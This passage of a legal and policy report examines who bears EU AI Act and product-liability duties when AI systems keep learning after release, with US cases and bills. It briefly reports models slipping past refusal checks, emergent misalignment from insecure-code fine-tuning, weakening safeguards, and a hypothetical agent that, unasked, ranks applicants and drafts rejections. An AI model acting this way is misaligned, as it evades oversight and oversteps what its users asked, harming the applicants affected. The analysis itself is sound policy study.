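Internal checks could still miss a real problem or flag one that doesn't exist. All 50 refusal features might remain while the model learned a way around them, or they might disappear because the model had started to produce the same refusals in another way. A developer that kept only the updates that passed the check could also end up selecting changes that the check can't detect. For now, developers should use internal checks to decide where to test the model's behaviour more carefully, not to replace those tests.

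## Who takes on the legal duties when a deployer or user changes the system?

A developer can freeze a model before release, but a customer who gets a copy can train it further. Customers can also unintentionally change a system that learns from use. The EU's AI Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider.

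### How a customer becomes the provider

The current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, gives three ways for a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party to become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
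- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems.

The retailer that added promotions and video analysis to its recruitment tool probably falls under the second rule. A company that turns a general chat assistant into a CV-ranking tool falls under the third. Article 25 lets a contract assign the duties to someone else in the case of rebranding, but not under the other two rules. In those two cases, a vendor and its customer can agree on who pays for a new assessment, but their contract can't prevent the customer from legally becoming the provider.

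The new provider takes on all the provider's duties. It must put the system through a conformity assessment, keep technical documentation, run a quality-management system, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. These duties are a lot of work for an organisation that bought software because it couldn't build its own.

Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, report in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that companies try to avoid taking on these duties. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue. One example is Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks and insurers build AI agents. It concluded, after legal advice, that it was usually a distributor, because it adds prompts and document search to other companies' models without altering them, doesn't train on clients' data, and excludes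 high-risk uses. But calling itself a distributor gives it limited protection, because Article 25 applies to distributors too.

### What the first provider still owes

Once a customer becomes the provider, the original provider no longer has that role for "that specific AI system". If a vendor has supplied a system to 200 hospitals and one of them substantially modifies its copy, the vendor remains the provider for the other 199.

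The vendor must still cooperate closely with that hospital. Amendments in 2026 specified that the vendor has to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The hospital needs this help to re-test the system, because without the original test results it has no baseline for comparison. But Article 25 protects trade secrets, so the vendor could still refuse to hand over its training data or weights.

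The hospital may also need help from other companies. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with suppliers of its models, tools, services and components, covering the information, access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a provider may have a contract with a cloud company but none with the developer of the model that the cloud company hosts. A hospital that has just become a provider could be even further removed from the people who know how the model works.

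### When the first provider has ruled out high-risk use

The first provider doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The customer still becomes the provider, but has to meet the provider's legal duties without the first provider's help.

This wording fits a chat assistant that a customer turns into a recruitment tool, but not a recruitment tool that a customer retrains, because that system was already high-risk. The exception therefore seems to cover only changes of purpose, so the hospital's vendor couldn't use it.

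CERRE lists several open questions, including where a provider's ban on high-risk use has to appear and whether the provider must also enforce it by technical means. The duty to make written agreements with suppliers has no matching exception, so a company that forbids high-risk use might avoid the duty to cooperate under one paragraph of Article 25 and still owe help under another because its product has become a component of someone else's high-risk system.

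The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would at least make it risky for a company to restrict high-risk uses in name only. If the company's marketing contradicted the restriction, it would already be the provider of a high-risk system, so its customer wouldn't have changed the system into one.

Endal and colleagues describe a more convincing approach by a business that sells a platform for company chatbots built on GPT-4. It excludes high-risk uses through both its usage policy and technical limits. Regulators should expect similar measures wherever feasible. Otherwise a vendor could sell an assistant to HR departments, exclude high-risk uses with one sentence in its terms, and leave its customers with all the legal duties but without the documents they need to meet them.

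### Nobody has to report the change

Deployers of high-risk systems have monitoring duties of their own under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch how it performs, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must also report serious incidents immediately.

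These duties depend on whether there is a danger, so a deployer that retrains a system and sees nothing wrong may have nothing to report. CERRE finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the first provider that it has modified the system. Providers have to register many high-risk systems in an EU database, but the first provider would have to search it to learn of the modification. The first provider also can't easily monitor for modifications, especially if thousands of customers use its system through an API (a connection between programs).

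A vendor might therefore still think it is the provider after the role has passed to a customer, while the customer thinks the vendor is doing the monitoring. The vendor might also send its next routine update to the customer's retrained copy, creating a combination that neither has tested. A short notice from the customer would prevent this with almost no effort, and contracts should require one even if the law doesn't. In May 2026 the European Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be a good place to recommend such a notice.

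### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Article 25 covers AI systems, but general-purpose models have separate duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the AI Act doesn't specify who must comply with those duties after somebody modifies a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification took more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original.

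If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model.

To see how high the threshold is, take a model with 400 billion parameters (roughly, weights) whose developer used $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train it. The threshold is a third of that, or $10^{25}$. For many language models, the Commission's guidelines approximate the operations needed for training as

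$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a chemical company has its own copy of this model, which learns from one billion tokens of the company's work. That takes

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^9 = 2.4 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations},$$

or 0.024% of the threshold. Here is how that compares with other kinds of learning:

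| What the copy learns from | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in a memory, with no training | 0 | 0% |
| 6,000 short programs of 500 tokens each | $7.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.00007% |
| One billion tokens of use | $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.024% |
| One billion tokens a day for a year | $8.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 8.8% |
| About 4.2 trillion tokens | $10^{25}$ | 100% |

At a billion tokens a day, the copy would take more than eleven years to reach the threshold, or just under four years if the company didn't know the original figure and had to use the fallback. It is also unclear whether a year of nightly updates counts as one modification or as 365 separate ones, each far below the threshold.

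Behaviour can change with far less training than it takes to meet the one-third rule. Betley and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on about 6,000 insecure programs, and Shao and colleagues' coding agent became less safe through notes alone. The rule is a reasonable way to identify someone who has more or less built a new model, but it is nearly useless for detecting dangerous changes in behaviour.

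Endal and colleagues make a similar criticism and stress that the threshold is only indicative, so a modification that used little compute but greatly increased a model's systemic risk could in principle still make the modifier a provider. The European Commission leaves less room for this on its question-and-answer page, where it describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they exceed one-third. A company that stays below the threshold will probably assume it has not become a provider.

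#### What a modifier has to do

For most general-purpose models, a modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties, which cover only the modification. It must add its changes and new data sources to the technical documentation, apply a copyright policy to the data it used, and publish a summary of that data.

If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the full duties to assess and reduce those risks. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which seems optimistic.

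The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the threshold today and that it may change its approach as technology develops. For now, a company like the chemical firm can let its copy learn for years without becoming the provider of a model. The company could still become the provider of a high-risk system if it used the copy to rank job applicants, however little training that took.

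### Four changes, and who makes them

Article 25 applies to whoever "makes" a substantial modification or "modifies" a system's purpose. These verbs fit a person who decides to change something, but they become harder to apply the more automatically the system learns.

#### A hospital retrains on purpose

A hospital buys software that estimates each patient's surgical risk, then has its own engineers retrain it on data from local patients. If the vendor's conformity assessment didn't foresee local retraining, and the retraining affects the software's compliance, the hospital becomes the provider. For software of this kind, the hospital will usually need an independent assessor. EU medical device law has a similar rule for anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance.

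The hospital stays a deployer if the vendor planned for local retraining and the retrained version remains within the limits the vendor assessed. Hospitals that expect to retrain should therefore ask about those limits before they buy.

Responsibility is less obvious if the hospital asks for the change and supplies its records, but the vendor's engineers do the retraining. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made a modification. The same approach would make the vendor responsible here, which seems right because the vendor could test the new version and refuse to release it.

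#### An employer's feedback shifts the rankings

A recruitment tool learns from recruiters, who mark candidates as good or poor matches. At one company, recruiters tend to favour graduates of two universities, and after three months the tool ranks other candidates lower, even though nobody at the company decided to modify it.

The vendor more plausibly made this change than the employer did, because it built the tool to learn, chose what counts as feedback and could have limited the effect. If the rankings stay within limits that the vendor set in the first assessment, the AI Act's exception for learning systems applies and there is no substantial modification. If they go beyond those limits, the system probably needs a new assessment, and Article 25 doesn't make clear whether the recruiters' clicks made the employer responsible for it.

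When a hiring system learns from recruiters' clicks, the resulting changes generally shouldn't count as the employer's modifications. Otherwise, an employer could become a provider under the EU AI Act by using the product exactly as intended. The case for treating the employer as the provider is stronger if it ignored the vendor's instructions, for instance by switching off a limit on learning. Employers must also make sure that the input data they control is relevant and representative. But the Act defines input data as the data from which a system produces its output, which describes a CV better than a recruiter's click.

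Even if the vendor is responsible, it may not be able to see a problem when the tool runs on the employer's computers. The employer's monitoring is then the only way to detect it, and the vendor's instructions should explain what to measure and how often.

#### A consumer's chats teach a shared model

A developer may regularly train an assistant's shared model on its conversations with millions of people. Ordinary consumers aren't deployers under the AI Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. They also don't change the model in any useful sense, because the developer decides to train on their conversations and each person supplies very little of the data. If a million people supply one billion tokens, each contributes 1,000 on average.

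The developer therefore keeps its duties, as it does after any other training of its own model. It should keep them even if a group of users deliberately tries to teach the model something harmful, since only the developer can screen the conversations and test the result.

The position of businesses that have built on the shared model is less clear. A recruitment vendor's tool could start ranking people differently because the underlying model has learned new behaviour from consumers. The vendor remains the tool's provider and may need a new assessment. Its written agreement with the developer should require notice of such updates, but Article 25(4) doesn't list notice of changes among the required terms.

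#### An agent moves into a high-risk task by itself

An office manager asks a general-purpose agent to clear a crowded inbox. Some of the emails are job applications, so the agent, without being asked, ranks the applicants and drafts rejections for those at the bottom. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use.

CERRE considers Article 25 a poor fit here because the system's purpose comes from its own behaviour rather than anyone's decision. The agent can't be the provider, since a provider must be a person or an organisation. The manager didn't give the agent a new purpose. Its developer may not have intended it for recruitment either, and the Act defines a system's purpose by what its provider intends.

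The draft guidelines on high-risk systems might make the developer responsible if it hadn't consistently excluded uses such as recruitment. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines also address agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This helps classify the agent, but doesn't settle who is responsible when the developer excluded recruitment and the agent did it anyway.

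A sensible rule would give the employer a chance to notice the agent's ranking. If the employer discards it, the agent has malfunctioned, and the developer should find out why. If the employer sends the rejections or lets the agent continue, it has adopted the new purpose and should take on the provider's duties. Those duties should also begin once the employer ought reasonably to have known about the ranking, so that it can't avoid them by never looking.

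Agents also create a problem with suppliers, because an agent may call a search engine or another web service while it works. Schnurr notes that the provider of that service may not know it has become part of a high-risk system. A written agreement with every such provider is unrealistic. The open-source exemption generally doesn't help, because a service that is free to use isn't necessarily open-source.

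### Should the duties move?

The first provider usually knows the system best. It has the original tests, the engineers and often the weights, and it can spread the cost of an assessment over all its customers. If 200 hospitals each retrain the same software and become providers, they may need 200 assessments, many done by people who have never done one before. Some hospitals would probably keep using a poor model rather than retrain it and take on the duties. A rule that shifts duties to customers too easily also gives vendors a reason to leave risky changes to them.

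But the first provider can't test for a use it has never heard of. The hospital knows its patients, and it chose to retrain. If the vendor stayed responsible for everything a customer did, the vendor would have good reason to forbid all modifications, including useful ones. Developers of open models couldn't enforce such a ban, because anyone can download the weights. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses, including valuable medical ones, if their duties to help seem uncertain or excessive. Some members of CERRE, which published Schnurr's paper, are such suppliers, but the concern is plausible.

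Under the rules for models, a modifier normally answers only for its modification, whereas Article 25 transfers the provider's whole role at once. That approach works best when the company that builds a system is clearly distinct from the company that uses it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A system that learns in use blurs these categories, because a deployer can end up fine-tuning it through ordinary work.

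When a system keeps learning after release, whoever can limit the learning, test the result and switch the learning off should be legally responsible for what the system learns. That would usually be the vendor when learning is built into the product, and the customer when the customer chooses to retrain a copy. If the vendor controls the learning but only the customer can see the results, each should be legally required to tell the other what it changes or finds.

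## Who pays when learned behaviour causes harm?

The AI Act makes companies test and document their systems, but it doesn't make them compensate the people those systems injure. Compensation depends on liability law, which the EU is about to change. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but a correction in May brought the date forward by a day.)

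A directive works through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing their laws. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company and has to use existing national law.

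### Liability without fault

The directive imposes strict liability, so a developer may have to pay even if it ran every recommended test. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

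The directive covers only some kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not let companies claim for their own losses. Under its preamble, financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool whose behaviour has drifted therefore gets no compensation under the directive.

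### What changes when a product learns

A hypothetical app recommends insulin doses and learns from each user's meals and blood sugar. After eight months, one copy recommends too high a dose, and its user ends up in hospital. The company can prove that the app was safe on the day she installed it.

The manufacturer of an ordinary product isn't liable if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. But the directive removes this defence for software that is still within the manufacturer's control, and its preamble explicitly includes defects that arise through machine-learning algorithms. A manufacturer has control if it makes or approves a change, or if it can still supply updates. The insulin company can update its app, so it can't use the defence that the defect arose during the eight months of learning.

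Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. According to Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Warning customers that the app may learn unexpected behaviour won't protect the company, because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe and a contract can't exclude liability to an injured person.

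The company may have another defence. It isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific and technical knowledge available while the company controlled the app. If learning systems turn out to be chaotic, as Pacchiardi and colleagues think possible, companies will surely argue that nobody could have predicted what a particular copy would do. But the defence concerns discovering a defect, which is easier than predicting one. The defence should fail if a test of this copy in the seventh month would have revealed the problem, but it is stronger if the copy went wrong an hour before the injury.

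Countries can exclude this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany is keeping it for most products, according to Reed Smith.

### Learning as a substantial modification

Recital 40 says that a substantial modification can result from "the continuous learning of an AI system". The product then counts as newly supplied or put into service at the time of the modification. Learning counts as a substantial modification only if it meets the directive's definition, which comes mostly from product safety law.

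For a high-risk AI system, the Product Liability Directive uses the AI Act's test of substantial modification, so changes that the provider determined in advance shouldn't count. Where safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it was unforeseen and creates a different hazard or a greater risk, which is much the same test as the Blue Guide's. This second test could cover changes to a general-purpose assistant that has no assessed purpose under the AI Act.

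The original developer is liable for defects in software under its control, whether or not a modification was substantial. That classification matters more for other companies and for time limits.

#### When a customer makes the change

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrains its surgical-risk software may therefore have to compensate injured patients, as well as becoming the provider under the AI Act.

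A hospital that retrains an AI system can avoid liability if it proves that the damage relates to a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. Someone who put a new motor in a bench saw could prove this if the saw's old, cracked handle caused the injury. It is much harder to prove for a neural network, since retraining can change its answers about unrelated subjects.

The definition of control lists approving a change and being able to supply updates, but doesn't say whether either is enough on its own. If the ability to supply updates is enough, the hospital's retraining happened within the vendor's control, and the hospital wouldn't count as a manufacturer even if the vendor knew nothing about the retraining. Courts would do better to ask who made or approved the particular change. The preamble offers some support for this approach, because it says a manufacturer doesn't consent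 to a connection with another product merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it.

#### The ten-year limit

The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If the insulin app went on sale in January 2027, claims would expire in January 2037. If learning substantially modified it in June 2033, claims about the modified app would expire in June 2043.

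But the app might change only a little each week, with no single change being substantial. Suppose it learns something dangerous in December 2036 and injures someone in February 2037. The claim would be a month too late, even though the dangerous behaviour was only two months old. A court could avoid this by treating years of learning as a single modification, but it would have to choose a date for that modification, which had no clear beginning.

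Recital 40 may also bring older systems under the directive. A system first sold in 2025 is outside its scope, but if learning substantially modifies that system in 2027, it arguably becomes a new product.

### When the harmful version no longer exists

By the time the insulin user goes to court, her app may have changed hundreds of times, and she has to prove a defect in a version that nobody can run any more.

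Under the directive, once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The company may have to create a document, such as a timeline of the app's updates, from records it already has. If it fails to disclose what the court orders, the court must presume that the app was defective.

The court must also presume a defect if there was an obvious malfunction, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The lack of a legally required logging function can count as such a failure. A recommendation of ten times the usual dose might be an obvious malfunction, but one that was 20% too high probably wouldn't be.

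In that harder case, she can argue that technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. She must still show that a defect was likely, but she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The duty to disclose evidence has a gap because it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that routinely overwrote the old weights may have nothing to disclose, and so may not have breached the duty. The deadlines make missing evidence more likely. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for only six months.

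Courts should count the loss of the app's old version as one of the claimant's excessive difficulties. Otherwise, a company that kept nothing could be better off than one that kept careful records. An innocent company could also use saved versions and update logs to rerun the user's data and show that the app had recommended a safe dose.

Group claims are also harder when each user's copy learns separately. A court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This reasoning works for an update that everybody receives, but a fault in one user's copy is weak evidence of a fault in a copy that learned from someone else.

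### The insurance agent

Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its general-purpose model. A software firm then retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it as a specialised tool. An insurance agent uses the tool, which learns from her work and gradually starts to discriminate illegally against some clients. The agent didn't intend this and may not have been able to detect it.

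The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover a client's loss from paying too much for insurance or being unable to get it. The client has suffered discrimination and perhaps financial loss, but no injury or damage to property. If the experience caused a medically recognised psychological illness, the directive might apply to that illness.

The client would otherwise have to use discrimination law, contract law or national rules on fault. She would most naturally claim against the insurer that refused her, even if the software firm was better placed to prevent the refusal. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gap this left and the case for trying again.

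#### The same tool causes an injury

Suppose the tool also authorises hospital treatment for people with health insurance. It learns from the agent's decisions and starts putting requests from one ethnic group at the back of the queue. A man with appendicitis waits two days for approval, and his appendix bursts.

The patient suffered a personal injury, so the directive can apply. The firm might argue that it supplied only information, which isn't a product, but the software itself delayed the approval. The patient would still have to show that the delay caused his injury.

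| Party | Role under the directive | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Manufacturer of the tool, which it designed to learn and can still update | Liable | Proof that nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Model developer | Manufacturer of a component | Liable only if the model itself was defective | Evidence that the model's safeguards were too easy to wear away |
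| Insurance agent | User of the tool | Not liable under the directive | A substantial modification that the firm didn't approve, such as removing limits on learning |

The agent's decisions don't reduce what the software firm owes the patient, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction when a third party's actions contributed to the damage. If the developer is also liable, the patient can recover the whole amount from either company, and the one that pays can seek a share from the other. The companies can agree by contract how to divide the cost, but that agreement can't reduce the patient's claim.

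But if the agent had deliberately trained the tool to delay those patients, she could be liable under national law for her own fault, whether or not she counted as a manufacturer.

### Learned behaviour in US courts

US product liability is mostly state law, and much of it goes back to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential legal text from 1965. Under that section, strict liability depends on the product reaching the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". Courts also commonly judge a product's design as it was at the time of sale.

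A developer could argue that its model was safe when sold and changed later. The best reply is that the model was already defective when sold, because it could learn without proper limits. In many states, the injured person would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as a model with frozen safeguards or a cap on learning.

Under negligence law, the injured person must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, whether the developer, the software firm or the insurance agent. Much depends on what each could have foreseen. Experiments such as those by Shao and colleagues make it harder for developers to say that nobody could have expected learning to weaken a safeguard, but an insurance agent is much less likely to have heard of them.

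No US court appears to have decided who pays when a system becomes harmful by learning after release, but some recent cases come close. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the app was defective.

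*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, includes both strict liability and negligence claims. That month OpenAI acknowledged that parts of ChatGPT's safety training could weaken over long conversations, which means the model's behaviour can change during use even though its weights stay the same. If a court treats this weakening as a design defect, developers will find it harder to argue that only a model's condition at the time of sale matters.

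*Mobley v. Workday* is more relevant to the insurance agent because it concerns discrimination. In May 2025, a federal court in California let job applicants over 40 pursue a collective claim that Workday's screening software had put them at a disadvantage. The court had already accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. This theory might not work in insurance, because the case concerns employment, but it gives victims of discrimination a possible claim against the software company, which the EU's directive does not.

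### Proposed US rules

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As described, the rule fits learned behaviour well, because hardly anyone intends an AI system to drift, and an injured person wouldn't have to argue about whether software is a product or whether the defect existed at the time of sale. It fits less well when a user deliberately teaches a model to do harm, because the user did intend the result. Congress would also need to settle whether a firm that retrains a model becomes its developer, which could decide which of the two companies pays in the insurance example.

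Other proposals differ on how much liability developers should bear. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act instead offered developers a conditional shield from liability in return for information about how they trained their models. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine the two. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems at federal level, but Leake & Andersson, in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, found it unclear whether the administration would support it.

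Two model bills for US states from the Future of Life Institute treat altered models in opposite ways. The product liability bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) makes frontier developers liable as manufacturers, "except where a third party has substantially altered the model". The strict liability bill, which covers catastrophic harm, holds developers that release their model weights liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable harm from altered versions. It also exempts deployers and users, according to the institute's summary. The difference makes some sense, because a customer that alters a model might be able to pay for one person's injury but not for a catastrophe.

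### Who should pay?

Developers currently understand their models best and also control what the models can do. Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning could shift that control to users, who know far less about the models. That would make each of the usual arguments about who should pay harder to apply.

#### The party best able to prevent the harm

One argument is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply, because it gives them a financial reason to do so. Suppose a software firm sells 1,000 insurance offices a tool that keeps learning after release. Without precautions, the tool causes an average of €300 of harm per office each year, or €300,000 in total. The firm could limit this learning for €60,000 a year and prevent €200,000 of harm. An office could pay an expert €500 to test its own copy, but this would prevent only €150 of harm.

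If the offices have to pay for the harm, none has a financial reason to hire the expert. If the firm has to pay, it saves money by limiting the learning. Each office could in theory pay the firm €60 to add the limit, but few would know enough about the risk to ask.

Even with the limit, €100 of harm remains per office. Suppose an office could prevent €60 of that by spending €20 worth of time reading the tool's monthly reports. If the firm always pays for all the harm, the office has little financial reason to read them. The firm should therefore pay by default, but be able to recover part of the cost from an office that ignored clear, practical instructions.

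If users control the learning, some may remove the limit. Even if half of them did, the limit would prevent €100,000 of harm and be worth its cost, so the firm should still have to provide it. But the firm has much less power over offices that remove the limit on their own computers, so those offices should bear more of the loss.

#### The party that profits

Another argument is that a business that earns money from a risk should pay for the harm that results. A firm can spread the cost over its customers, whereas one injured person might lose everything. In the example, the remaining €100,000 of harm would add €100 to each office's annual price.

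The fact that others benefit from a system is a good reason not to leave the loss with the victim, but it doesn't settle which of them should pay. The developer earns fees from the model, the software firm sells the tool, and the insurance office saves staff time. When users control the learning, they may also get most of its benefits. Profit is also a poor guide to who can prevent harm. A software firm could earn more from the tool than the developer does, while knowing much less about the model. The argument also doesn't work for researchers who give a model away, and the EU directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

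#### The party that caused the change

The agent caused the tool to discriminate, in the sense that it wouldn't have happened without her. That is a strong reason to make her pay if she did it deliberately, but a weak one if she did her job normally and the software firm decided what the tool would learn from it. In that case, making her pay would punish someone who couldn't have known what to avoid, and could discourage others from using helpful tools. When a model learns from millions of people, it may be impossible to identify who caused a particular change.

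Even users who act deliberately may be hard to find or unable to pay, as Wilf-Townsend points out. Under the EU directive, the victim can still recover from the manufacturer if the product was defective, for example because its safeguards were unreasonably easy to remove. If it wasn't defective, the victim may get nothing. The directive allows, but doesn't require, countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who can't recover from anyone.
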